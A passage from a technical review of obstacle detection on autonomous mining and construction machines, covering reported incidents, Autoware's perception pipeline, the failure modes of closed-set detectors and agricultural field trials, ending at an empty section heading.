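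Rio Tinto's figures are much more favourable to automation. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the company counted about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. They caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the manual sites in other ways. The Australian mines might have wider roads, for example, or fewer small vehicles. BHP says Jimblebar has 75% fewer collision incidents than its non-autonomous mines, but that comparison has the same weakness.

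The reduction in collisions is still likely to be real. Two companies report large differences in the same direction, and there is an obvious reason for them, since the control system doesn't assign two trucks the same piece of road at the same time. At Jimblebar, manual trucks had failed to give way 74 times, and this kind of incident between haul trucks disappeared. The manual haulage used for comparison is also dangerous. NIOSH (2022) counted 54 fatal incidents involving haul trucks at US surface mines between 2005 and 2021.

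But this benefit comes from central traffic control, and we can learn little from it about perception. An excavator that shares a site with delivery drivers, surveyors and other firms' machines has no such system, so its makers can't cite Rio Tinto's figures as evidence of safety.

Jimblebar's driverless rate is also about 3,200 times Rio Tinto's, which can't reflect a difference in safety. Jimblebar's rate includes everything that staff entered in a database, from lane departures to damaged truck bodies, while Rio Tinto's includes only near collisions. Readers will be able to interpret a construction company's incident rate only if the company defines what it counts as an incident.

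### The drill rig and the dozer

On October 9, 2018, a driverless drill rig at an open pit in Western Australia was moving to a new set of drill holes when it hit a parked light vehicle. Someone stopped the rig and told a supervisor. Nobody was hurt. The mine took the rest of its autonomous fleet out of service while staff tested the hazard detection systems, and an investigation began. The regulator's summary doesn't include the results of the tests or the investigation.

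Parked pickups are among the most ordinary objects on a mine, so the object's rarity doesn't explain this failure. The pickup may have been in an unfamiliar position or too close to the rig for the sensors to cover, or the rig may have had a faulty sensor. Each explanation would call for a different repair. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the summaries typically don't explain why a rig's obstacle avoidance failed, and they conclude only that the technology is fallible. A drill rig is a better comparison for an excavator than a haul truck is, because it is a slow tracked machine that does most of its work in one place.

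The second case involved a dozer at Peabody Energy's Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, where semi-autonomous dozers were pushing rock and soil in parallel lanes called slots. An operator drove the first push from a remote workstation, and the dozer then repeated it in the same slot for up to 12 passes. On May 27, 2019, a trainee under instruction was supervising three of these dozers.

A manned excavator was working behind the slots, pulling loose material off the steep face at the back of the pit. A windrow separated it from the dozers, and a site rule prohibited manned machines from entering any slot in use. At about 1:40 p.m. the excavator moved past the end of the windrow into slot 16 as a dozer was reversing to begin its next push. The dozer hit the back of the excavator and shoved it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the face. It kept reversing toward its programmed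 coordinates and hit the excavator several more times. The dozer then lost traction, and its control system shut down with a fault about 14 seconds after the first impact.

Rescuers freed the excavator's trapped driver, who was unhurt, according to Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*. The trainee had been trying to find a fault on another dozer, whose cameras filled the main screens. The views from the dozer that crashed were in a small panel at the side.

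No collision avoidance system was operating at the time. Almost any working detector would have found the excavator, which is large, solid and familiar, but detection depended entirely on a trainee who was looking at something else. The Wilpinjong incident is therefore an example of a machine operating without perception rather than of a perception system failing. The first version of Komatsu's tracked carrier could hit an excavator in the same way if the excavator's positioning device failed.

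The dozer also did not react to the impact, and its software continued the task until the tracks slipped. A simple rule, such as stopping when the machine pushes hard and barely moves, might have ended the contact sooner, but it is difficult to set for a dozer because pushing hard is part of its normal work.

### Incidents from 2023 to 2026

British Columbia's mining regulator publishes a weekly list of incidents, with a sentence or two on each. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2023) for May 8 to 14 contains the clearest missed detection in any of these records. Five driverless haul trucks drove over a rock that had spilled onto the road because their optical detection system did not detect it. Two trucks were damaged. The mine found out only because one truck developed a steering fault, which led staff to inspect it and review the video. If the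 rock had been slightly smaller, the mine might never have learned that the trucks had failed to detect it.

In July 2026, a driverless truck going uphill at about 12 km/h hit a rock, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Reported Incidents* (2026). A truck at that speed needs only a few metres to stop, so its sensors probably missed the rock altogether, unless the rock had just rolled into its path.

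Sliding is much more common in these lists. At least six driverless trucks slid or spun in the province between August 2025 and June 2026:

- In August 2025 a truck travelling at about 46 km/h slid 38 metres and stopped in the opposite lane, according to that week's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) from the Government of British Columbia.
- In February 2026 a truck spun on a ramp and slid backwards, as the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) records.
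- The following week two loaded trucks slid, and one came to rest in the oncoming lane, according to the Government of British Columbia.
- In June 2026 two empty trucks spun 180 degrees on their way down a ramp, and one of them had slid beside a grader, according to the Government of British Columbia.

If the truck in the August case slid from 46 km/h to a standstill in 38 metres, it decelerated at about 2.1 m/s². A truck at 60 km/h on the same surface would need roughly 65 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A sensor that reliably detects a rock at 50 metres might be adequate at that speed on a dry road, but not on this one.

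The regulator rarely explains a slide, so nobody outside the mines can tell how many began with a sudden detection. One incident looks very similar to those at Jimblebar. In early 2025, an empty truck was leaving a dump at 54 km/h when it made an emergency stop and left its lane, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). The truck could have stopped for a real obstacle, a tumbleweed or a lost radio signal.

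People also continue to break the rules meant to keep them away from the trucks. In December 2025, a worker boarded a driverless truck to lubricate it without the required protection, according to the Government of British Columbia. In June 2026, a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded truck at an intersection. The truck stopped as it should, but only about 3 metres away, which is a small margin for a machine of that size. In August, another light vehicle entered an autonomous zone without the required safeguards (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

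In August 2025 the union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile reported that a driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and that another truck had overturned the week before, according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March, and that the collision with the shovel had put nobody in danger and was still under internal investigation. Neither side gave a cause, and the union has often been in conflict with BHP. A mining shovel is equivalent to a large excavator, so the investigation's findings would also be useful to construction companies.

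### Stops and faults that seldom reach a record

Regulators' lists include almost no nuisance stops, and the best figure for them comes from a manufacturer. On the Caterpillar page where he describes trucks stopping for kangaroos, consultant Jagath Samaraweera says the trucks stopped for dust nearly 200 times a day when the company first bought its lidar. He says they no longer even slow down for dust, and credits machine learning.

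It isn't clear whether the 200 daily stops were for each truck or for a whole fleet. A single truck running 24 hours a day would have stopped about every seven minutes, making it nearly useless, while trucks in a fleet of 20 would have averaged ten stops a day each, which would be expensive but workable. Samaraweera gives no date or site for the figure, and the claim that the problem is solved comes from promotional material. The admission that there was a problem is more credible, since a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate its own product's early faults. At 200 stops a day, the trucks would have taken just over two days to match the number of driverless incidents Jimblebar recorded in five financial years.

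When Caterpillar took its trucks to the Canadian oil sands, the trucks detected ruts in the soft, snowy roads as obstacles and stopped, which can leave a truck stuck in such ground. The company had to change the system so that the trucks would drive through the ruts. A soft haul road on an earthworks job after heavy rain could well cause the same problem for an articulated truck.

The clearest published account of a false detection on a building site comes from Rishabh Aggarwal, who runs Raise Robotics, in *What 5,000 Autonomous Hours in Heavy Industry Taught Us* (Engineering News-Record, July 2026). One of the company's mobile robots was marking façade panel positions on the eighth floor of a building in Austin, Texas, on a morning when the temperature fell to about −5°C. The robot's arm was designed to halt when its force sensors registered contact with a person or an object. The cold had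 thickened the lubricant in the arm's joints, and the sensors registered the extra resistance as a collision.

The arm repeatedly stopped with part of it extended near the edge of the floor, so the stop itself created a hazard. Field engineers needed two to three hours to move the arm by hand and bring the robot back from the edge. The company then replaced that model of arm throughout its fleet with one rated for a wider range of temperatures.

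The cause was the machine's own condition, so no set of pictures of unusual objects would have prevented the error. Excavators can make the same kind of error if their software uses hydraulic pressure to detect contact, because cold oil is thicker and raises the pressure at a given speed. Aggarwal reports more than 5,000 hours of semi-autonomous operation on 18 projects, but not how many other false stops the robots made in that time.

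Aggarwal published the story voluntarily. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so the incident would probably not have appeared in any official record. The same is true of most near misses, because somebody has to notice them and decide to report them, and there is often no one to notice when the cab has no driver.

Internal databases also have gaps. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched Jimblebar's database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some truck incidents they already knew about. Staff had filed many driverless incidents under financial impact instead, presumably because a truck that slides into a bank with nobody aboard costs money but causes no injuries. A company that counts only its safety reports could easily underestimate how many problems its driverless machines have.

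US records are even less informative. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses that US mines had reported between 2010 and 2020. A word search found 76 cases that seemed to concern automation, but they involved things like automatic doors, conveyors and a welding shield. None involved automated mining equipment, mainly because very few US mines had driverless machines in those years.

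No public database comparable to Western Australia's seems to exist for driverless construction machines. The Australian and Canadian records cover only mines. Employers in the United States must report deaths, amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions to the federal workplace safety agency, but not nuisance stops or minor vehicle damage. Bluelight's 60,000 safety stops are public only because the company chose to announce the total.

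## How the perception software processes an object it was not trained on

Incident records rarely include the reason a machine failed to detect something, partly because most manufacturers keep their perception software secret. Autoware, an open-source driving system originally written for cars, taxis and buses, is an exception, and its documentation and default settings are public. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting it to a large construction dump truck. Most of the team works for TIER IV, which is now developing driverless trucks with Komatsu. The paper is the best public account of a construction machine's perception software, although it provides example scenes from field tests and no detection rates. It also doesn't specify which of Autoware's default settings the truck keeps, so the defaults describe the standard software but may not match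 the truck's.

### From laser echo to obstacle on the dump truck

The truck's software first turns each lidar's echoes into points and merges the points from all the lidars. It then separates the ground from everything else, removes dust, and passes the remaining points to the object detector. The software can lose an object at any of these stages, and the detector can't find an object whose points were removed earlier.

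A single laser pulse may reflect partly off dust and partly off the ground behind it, so the first choice is which echo to keep. Many lidars can report the strongest, the nearest or the farthest. When Otsuki and colleagues kept the strongest echo, dense dust near the truck dominated the point cloud. Keeping the farthest echo, which they call the last return, preserved more of the ground and of the objects behind the dust, so they prefer it on dusty sites.

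Last-return mode probably discards some points from thin objects, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. A laser beam has some width, so part of a pulse can hit a thin object while the rest continues to the ground behind it. The lidar then keeps the return from the ground and discards the one from the object. A fence wire or a steel reinforcing bar could lose many of its points this way. This is an inference from how the mode works, and the field tests did not measure it.

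Autoware's standard ground filter divides the point cloud into sectors around the vehicle and classifies points by slope and height. On rough terrain, Otsuki and colleagues found that one set of thresholds marked uneven ground as obstacles, while another marked rocks and other small obstacles as ground. A newer filter, GSeg3D, did better in their comparison, though on only one scene. It separated a mannequin, a vehicle and some vegetation from the uneven ground, whereas the standard filter misclassified parts of them.

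Autoware's *Tuning perception*, a guide for developers, describes a hilly university campus where the default settings produced false obstacle points at speed bumps, which could stop the vehicle on an empty road. The guide's solution is to raise the slope limit from 10 to 30 degrees and the height threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, but it warns that the software may then miss real objects. This could be serious on a building site, because loose soil often settles into heaps with sides of only 30 to 35 degrees, close to the new limit. The software could also detect a lapwing as an obstacle in flight but classify it as ground once it lands.

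No height threshold solves the problem completely. Otsuki and colleagues point out that a truck may be able to drive through a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. The right decision also depends on the truck's shape, load and motion, so engineers can't simply store it in a map.

The next filter removes dust. On these sites, it came from wind, tyres, loading, dumping, spilled material and engine exhaust. Dust echoes are usually weak, scattered and brief. Comparing every point with its neighbours, or with earlier scans, takes a lot of computing, so the team filters by echo intensity alone. In one test, a vehicle raised a dense cloud, and the points with an intensity of 1 or less closely matched the dust and the ground it obscured. Cones and a mannequin behind the cloud returned stronger echoes.

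A single intensity threshold fails when a truck carries several kinds of lidar, because a value of 1 on one model may mean something different on another. Otsuki and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each sensor and flag low-intensity points before merging the point clouds. The flagged points stay in the data during ground removal, because deleting them earlier would make the ground estimate unstable. The software then deletes only the flagged points that don't belong to the ground.

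### Why a closed-set detector ignores a bird or misnames it

The remaining points go to a detector. CenterPoint, a standard Autoware model, detects five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It is a closed-set detector, so it can label objects only as one of the classes it was trained on, which do not include birds, excavators, rocks or traffic cones. Public off-road recordings would be of limited use for training a better model because, as Otsuki and colleagues note, most come from small robots or car-sized vehicles, which have different viewpoints and blind spots from a large dump truck.

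A closed-set detector may miss an unfamiliar object or assign it a known class with too much confidence. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes both failures. One of its examples is an object flying towards the vehicle.

Detectors miss objects partly because of how they are trained. People draw boxes around objects of the listed classes, and the training program penalises the detector for reporting anything outside the boxes. If 500 training images contain a gull that nobody boxed, each of them trains the detector to treat gulls as background. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) identifies this as a basic difference between detecting objects and classifying whole images. An object that never appeared in the training images might even be easier to detect than the gull, because the detector has not been trained to ignore it.

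Labelling rare objects doesn't help if the developers later discard the labels. For *nuScenes* (2020), a large public collection of city driving data, annotators labelled 23 classes, including animals and debris. The developers kept only ten for the detection task, merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Animals and debris both became "void". A detector trained only on these ten classes isn't trained to report a dog, and it may learn to suppress one, depending on how the training program handles void objects.

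A detector can learn to treat even people as background. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) explains that this can happen when annotators box only a few of the people in a group. Such a detector could easily miss some members of a survey crew standing close together. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) similarly notes that COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories, is densely annotated but still leaves many objects unlabelled.

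Misnaming often comes from the last step of the calculation. For each class i the network produces a raw score zᵢ, and many classifiers convert these scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The denominator sums over only the classes on the list, so their probabilities always add up to 1. In an invented example, a bird gets raw scores of 2.0 for "person", 0.5 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck". The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14. The detector reports a person with a probability of 7.39/10.14, or 0.73, although none of the three classes is right.

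Softmax also discards information that could have revealed the mistake. Subtracting 5 from every raw score gives −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9, which in many networks would mean that nothing on the list fits. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "person" still gets 0.73. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) calls this a closed-world assumption and argues that it causes confident errors on inputs unlike the training data.

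One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) notes that this reduces overconfidence to some extent. With a constant of 2, the bird's score for "person" falls from 0.73 to 0.54. The class is still wrong, and a machine that stops for anything above 0.5 would still stop.

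Many detectors add "background" as an extra class. If an object scores highest as background, the detector does not report it, which is the right result for a bird but not for a rock.

### Detectors with separate class scores

Some detectors score each class independently, usually by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to the class's raw score z. The resulting scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising unfamiliar images of plant disease, notes the advantage that every class can fall below the decision threshold at once. With the raw scores of −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9, the sigmoid gives "person" 0.05 and the other two classes 0.01 each.

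This works only if the raw scores are low. With the original scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.62 and 0.52, so the network labels the bird a person with even higher confidence and also labels it a car and a truck. A network trained with separate scores would produce different raw values, but they would not necessarily be low for an object it has never encountered.

CenterPoint belongs to this second group. According to *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2020), it produces a separate map for each class, with peaks where it places the centres of objects, so its errors can't come from softmax. By default, Autoware's version ignores any object that scores below 0.4 (Autoware's *lidar centerpoint*). A bird or a rock would probably score low on all five maps, and the software would not report it.

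Lidar detectors can still misclassify unfamiliar objects with high confidence. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) shows a scene in which a detector misclassified two unknown objects as known ones, and a small additional network then identified both as unknown. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that current lidar models often fail to recognise unexpected objects.

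*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in camera models that divide the surroundings into small cubes and label each one. An earlier method labeled clothing as a bicyclist. This kind of error is less dangerous than a missed detection because the model still marks the space as occupied, but it may lead the planner to predict that the clothing will move like a bicyclist.

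A planner can use a new class only if a detector supplies it. In June 2026, Autoware's developers added support for "animal" and "hazard" labels to the module that plans stops, according to the change log in ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*. The lidar detector in Autoware's *lidar transfusion* still has the same five classes as CenterPoint.

Autoware therefore has a second way to find obstacles, which doesn't depend on training. It groups nearby points into clusters and can track a cluster as an "unknown" object. The trucking company Aurora (2021) describes a similar policy for driving on roads. Its software first accounts for familiar objects, exhaust and sensor errors, then treats any remaining measurements as generic objects. In Aurora's example, the truck stops for a box that falls from a pickup. The same approach will make a construction machine stop for birds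 unless a later step excludes them.

### A bird's approach, step by step

Suppose a bird 0.4 metres across flies at 8 m/s towards a roller moving at 2 m/s, so the gap between them closes at 10 m/s. The roller's lidar has beams 0.2 degrees apart and scans ten times a second, so the bird is one metre closer in each scan. These values are illustrative, as are the stopping rules unless a source is named. For simplicity, only one row of beams hits the bird.

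Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 0.0035Z metres apart at distance Z. At 40 metres the spacing is 14 centimetres, so the bird spans about 3 points. At 10 metres the spacing is 3.5 centimetres, and the bird spans about 11 points.

| Time | Distance | Points on the bird | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 3 | Drops the points because the cluster is too small |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 6 | Drops them again |
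| 2.9 s | 11 m | 10 | Forms a cluster and starts a tentative track |
| 3.1 s | 9 m | 13 | Confirms the track, predicts a collision and brakes |
| 3.8 s | 3 m | 38 | Holds the roller at a standstill |

Autoware discards clusters of fewer than 10 points by default. It joins groups of points that are within 0.7 metres of each other, ignoring height, so a bird flying 2 metres above a worker's head becomes part of the worker's cluster. The lidar maker Blickfeld also requires 10 points per cluster by default, but first removes points with fewer than three neighbours within half a metre. At 40 metres, each of the bird's three points has only two neighbours, so this filter would delete them all.

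Developers can make the software detect the bird earlier by lowering the minimum number of points in a cluster. Autoware's tuning guide lowers it from 10 to 1 to detect small objects such as birds, cats and balls. The roller's software would then form a cluster for the bird at 40 metres, but also for every stray dust point that got through the other filters.

A tracker then checks whether the cluster is a real object. The roller's tracker requires the cluster to appear in three scans in a row, which delays confirmation by 0.2 seconds. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* does not pass unconfirmed tracks to the planner, and it drops a track after one second without a detection. MathWorks' *Track-Oriented Multi-Hypothesis Tracker* confirms a track immediately if the detection has a known class. Under this rule, the roller would stop sooner for a bird misclassified as a person than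 for an object correctly reported as unknown.

When the bird is 9 metres away, the planner extrapolates its path in a straight line and predicts a collision in 0.9 seconds. The bird would almost certainly turn away, but the tracker has only three positions from which to predict its path. The roller brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in about 0.7 seconds. Stopping does little to prevent the collision, because the bird accounts for most of the closing speed.

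Autoware might behave quite differently. By default its tracker estimates the speed of an unknown object but doesn't pass it on, so the planner may treat the bird as a stationary object that appears in a new place with each scan. A separate emergency braking module, described in Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, can work directly from lidar points and estimate speed itself. It brakes when an obstacle is closer than

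d = vt + v²/(2a) − sign(u) × u²/(2b) + m

The machine's speed is v, its response time is t and its deceleration is a. The obstacle's speed is u (negative if it is approaching) and its deceleration is b. The safety margin is m. The defaults are 1 second for t, 3 m/s² for a and b, and 2 metres for m. For a stationary obstacle ahead of the roller, d is 2 + 0.67 + 2, or about 4.7 metres.

The bird's own speed of 8 m/s changes the third term by 10.7 metres, but the documentation contradicts itself on whether this increases or reduces the distance at which the roller brakes. According to the formula, an approaching object increases the distance, so the roller would brake for the bird at 15.3 metres. According to the accompanying text, a negative speed reduces the distance, which gives −6 metres, so the roller would never brake. The formula makes more physical sense, but only the code or a test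 can show which rule the software follows.

The emergency brake might not respond to the bird anyway. Its default settings thin the point cloud to one point for each 5-centimetre square seen from above, and require at least 10 points in a cluster. If the software thins the cloud before it counts the points, a single row of points across a 0.4-metre bird is reduced to eight or nine, however close the bird comes.

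After a stop, the software must determine when the roller can move again. Autoware's *Surround Obstacle Checker* blocks a stationary vehicle from starting if an object is within 0.5 metres. It then lets the vehicle start only after there has been no object within 0.8 metres for two seconds. The extra distance and time prevent repeated starting and stopping when an object is near the 0.5-metre limit. But a bird that perches on the machine, or returns every second or so, could keep it stopped indefinitely.

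If each approach causes a 30-second delay, 20 approaches an hour add up to ten minutes. The actual delay depends mostly on whether a person has to approve the restart. Deere's remote staff need about 23 seconds to clear a false positive on a tractor, which would account for most of the 30 seconds. A roller that restarted by itself might lose only six seconds per approach, or two minutes an hour.

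### Where a single camera places a flying bird

Software that uses a single camera and assumes flat ground misjudges the distance to a flying bird, just as Volvo's system did with hopping kangaroos. It calculates the distance as Zh/(h − e), where Z is the true distance, h is the camera's height and e is the height of the bird's lowest point.

If a camera is on a 3-metre mast and a bird is 5 metres away and 2 metres up, the software places the bird on the ground at 5 × 3/(3 − 2), or 15 metres. If the bird flies level with the camera, its lowest point lies on the horizon and the formula divides by zero. A bird above the camera doesn't line up with any point on the ground, so the software must use another method or discard the detection.

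The error affects size and speed too. The bird fills the same number of pixels wherever the software places it, so tripling its distance also triples its estimated width. A 0.4-metre bird becomes a 1.2-metre object, which a minimum-size rule would be less likely to discard. If the bird approaches at a constant height and 10 m/s, the software estimates its speed as 30 m/s. The estimated time to collision is still correct, because 15 metres at 30 m/s and 5 metres at 10 m/s both take half a second. A planner that brakes based on time to collision could therefore respond correctly, but one that brakes based on distance would respond too late.

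People on uneven ground cause the same error. With the same camera, a worker 20 metres away appears to be 30 metres away when standing on a 1-metre bank, and 15 metres away when standing in a hole 1 metre deep with their feet visible. If the edge of the hole hides their feet, the lowest visible point is higher and the error changes. These distances are calculated from geometry and apply only to software that assumes the ground is flat. A trained model may estimate distance partly from an object's appearance, which would make its errors harder to predict.

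### How filters for false positives can hide real obstacles

Camera and lidar results can differ on where an object is, or whether it is there. If the camera places a bird at 15 metres and the lidar places it at 5, the fusion software may create two objects or reject one of the detections. A simple way to prevent nuisance stops is to require both sensors to detect an object before the machine responds to it. The machine then ignores a dust cloud that only the lidar detects as an object. At night, however, the same rule can make the machine ignore a worker whom the lidar detects correctly but the camera misses.

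Poor timing can make the camera and lidar disagree even when both are accurate. Autoware needs the time offset between images and lidar scans to combine them. Its default settings list delays of 0.062 to 0.147 seconds for six cameras, and according to the tuning guide, developers can start with zero if they haven't measured theirs. Suppose the offset is wrong by 0.1 seconds and a bird 10 metres away crosses the view at 10 m/s. The bird moves 1 metre in that time, which is 100 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Since the bird is 40 pixels wide, its camera and lidar detections no longer overlap.

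A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 pixels in the same time, so the two detections still overlap. Timing errors therefore mostly affect small, fast objects. They may be harmless when the object is a bird, but they can also affect the detection of a brick falling from a bucket.

Misaligned sensors have a similar effect. Large trucks often travel to a site in pieces, and Otsuki and colleagues explain that workers may remove or reposition the sensors during reassembly. The usual alignment procedures rely on flat ground and overlapping sensor views that contain distinctive features, which a construction site may not provide. A sensor turned by 1 degree misplaces an object 20 metres away by 35 centimetres, more than the width of a helmet.

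The dust filter might also delete a real object behind the dust. In the test by Otsuki and colleagues, the filter's threshold caught ground behind the dust as well as the dust itself, because the cloud had weakened the ground's echoes. The ground stayed in the data only because the software treats it separately. A dark object behind the same cloud might return equally weak echoes, and the filter would delete them. The cones and mannequin passed the test, but cones often have reflective bands, and the paper doesn't report a test with dark clothing or a dirty rock. The risk of deleting a person is inferred from the weakened ground echoes observed in the field.

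Filters for other weather normally delete some real points too. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, tested a filter that uses distance and echo strength to remove snow from lidar data. Its precision and recall were both above 90%, so it removed most of the snow, but up to a tenth of the points it deleted could have been real. Such losses would hardly affect a nearby truck with a thousand points, but a distant worker with 12 could lose three and fall below the minimum of 10.

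One filter can also remove lidar points that another filter checks for. Autoware's *detected_object_validation* can delete any detection supported by fewer than 10 lidar points, to eliminate obvious false positives. If the dust filter has already removed most of a worker's points, the validation step may delete a correct detection of that worker, even though both filters worked as designed.

Minimum-size rules reduce the distance at which a machine can detect small obstacles. For example, a truck travelling at 40 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop with Autoware's default response time and deceleration. At that distance, a lidar with 0.2-degree spacing in both directions gets about seven points from a rock 30 centimetres wide and high, so a rule requiring at least 10 points discards the rock. The lidar gets 10 points from it at about 27 metres. If the truck responds then, it hits the rock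 at around 19 km/h. This illustrative calculation is optimistic because it ignores dust and assumes that the ground filter leaves every point on the rock.

Thin objects may never pass the test. An upright reinforcing bar fills only one or two squares of the emergency brake's 5-centimetre grid, no matter how tall or close it is. A person fills more squares and is more likely to pass, unless a wall or a pile of soil hides most of the body.

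Some rules filter by location or time instead of size. Autoware's lane filter deletes unknown objects outside the mapped lanes by default, which makes sense on a city street with bushes beside it. On a construction site, the filter would delete a rock or an unrecognised person in an unmapped dumping area. Developers can turn it off, as in the tuning guide, but bushes and birds then remain in the object list as possible obstacles.

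Autoware's *Collision Detector* ignores an unknown object for 10 seconds if the object first appears within 5 metres of the vehicle, stays within that distance and keeps the same class. This rule seems well suited to birds, but it could also apply to a worker who climbs out of a trench beside a roller and is first detected as an unknown object. If a detector soon classifies the worker as a pedestrian, the exclusion ends. Otherwise, the module's main remaining protection is its check of the raw lidar points, which by default reports a collision only when something is within 15 centimetres of the vehicle.

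## Field trials of obstacle detection in dust, vegetation and mud

Engineers can estimate how far away a machine should detect a rock from its lidar's beam spacing and its filter's minimum cluster size, but they have to drive the machine toward one to measure the actual distance. Field trials have used tractors, an off-road buggy and a weeding rover, mostly with people, mannequins, barrels and boxes as obstacles. They provide fairly good evidence on detection range and on obstacles hidden in vegetation, but much less on real dust. Few trials included an animal or a harmless object that the machine should have ignored.

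### People and barrels in long grass

A car's software can use lidar to treat anything that sticks out of the road as an obstacle. *TractorEYE* (Christiansen, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Aarhus University in Denmark, explains that this approach fails on farmland because crops also stick out of the ground, and a child or a person lying down may be lower than the plants. Overgrown verges and uncleared land cause the same problem at the start of an earthworks job.

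The Aarhus group ran several trials with tractors and published the recordings of one. *FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017) describes about two hours of data from a tractor mowing a 3.3-hectare field on October 25, 2016. The tractor carried a lidar, a radar, a thermal camera and several ordinary cameras. The obstacles included rocks, barrels, vehicles, and mannequins the size of adults and children. In another session, four people walked at random, repeatedly crossed the tractor's path, and sometimes sat or lay down. A drone filmed them from about 75 metres up so the researchers could work out where each person was.

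FieldSAFE is a dataset for testing obstacle detectors, and its paper contains no detection scores. All the recordings come from one field on one day, so they can't show how rain or dust affects the sensors. They include no animals, although Kragh and colleagues mention that camera software may miss camouflaged ones. Researchers still use the recordings because few others exist. *Addressing the challenges of loop detection in agricultural environments* (2024) used them to test whether a vehicle can recognise a place it has already visited, and called for more data from open fields.

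Some of the same researchers had already tested a detector that needs no list of obstacles. In *DeepAnomaly*, Christiansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) gave a program pictures of an ordinary grass field and had it flag whatever looked different. This is called class-agnostic detection because the program doesn't name what it finds.

DeepAnomaly uses a neural network trained on everyday photographs to convert each patch of an image into 256 numbers, called features. Some features respond strongly to grass, for example, and others to parts of people or vehicles. From pictures of the field, the program calculates each feature's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. For every patch of a new image, it adds up (xᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² over all the features, where xᵢ is the patch's value for feature i. If the total is above a threshold, the program labels the patch an anomaly.

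As an invented example, suppose there are only two features. The "grass" feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the "person" feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A patch of grass with values of 9 and 1.2 gets a total of 0.25 + 0.16, or about 0.4. A patch where grass half hides a person might have values of 4 and 4, for a total of 9 + 36, or 45. A tent or a sheet of metal would also get a high total if its features were unusual for grass, even if the network had never been trained to classify it.

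The researchers recorded the images from a tractor mowing a 7.5-hectare field on a partly cloudy day in June 2015. They built the model of normal grass from 56 images and tested it on 48 others, which showed people, mannequins, barrels, houses and wells. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of people found). A detector with 72% precision and 72% recall would have an F1 of 0.72. DeepAnomaly scored 0.720 for people, and the best of four conventional detectors, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.562. The two performed about equally within 30 metres, but DeepAnomaly was better at 45 to 90 metres.

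These figures probably overstate DeepAnomaly's performance, because Christiansen and colleagues tried 460 versions of the program and chose both the version and its threshold using the same 48 images. They took the images 2 to 20 metres from the staged obstacles, so the people detected at 45 metres or more were probably others in the background, such as the onlookers. They scored only the detection of people, so the evidence that DeepAnomaly finds unknown objects is limited to example images, in which it marked a well cover and a person with only one arm showing.

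DeepAnomaly would be hard to use on a construction site, which is full of ruts, pipes and parked machines. Christiansen and colleagues say that it requires uniform surroundings in which unusual things are rare. If a roller is in view while DeepAnomaly is learning what is normal, it may learn to ignore rollers. The trial also did not include harmless anomalies, such as a gull on the mown grass, which DeepAnomaly would probably flag.

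Later researchers also looked for anomalies, but with different software. *Anomaly Detection for Agricultural Vehicles Using Autoencoders* uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal images and reproduce anything new poorly. *Framework for environment perception* combines an autoencoder with a detector that recognizes only seven classes of farm machinery and bales, and labels everything else "unknown". People are not among the seven classes, so the system can detect a person only as an unknown object.

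Grillon, a weeding rover that travels at 1.2 metres per second, carries its lidar 80 centimetres above the ground because a lower one would report the crop as an obstacle. Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* that the lidar therefore can't detect anything shorter than 80 centimetres. Their solution is a camera program that learns only from images without obstacles. It compares each image with the preceding ones, which helps it allow for the rover's own movement.

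In a rapeseed field, the program scored 0.973 for detecting obstacles, which means it would give a random image with an obstacle a higher anomaly score than a random clear image about 97% of the time. A faster version takes 14 milliseconds per image, during which the rover moves less than 2 centimetres. These results are excellent, but the score doesn't measure how often the rover would stop for nothing. If it checked ten images a second and 1% of the clear ones set off an alarm, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour.

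### Rain, dust and soft ground

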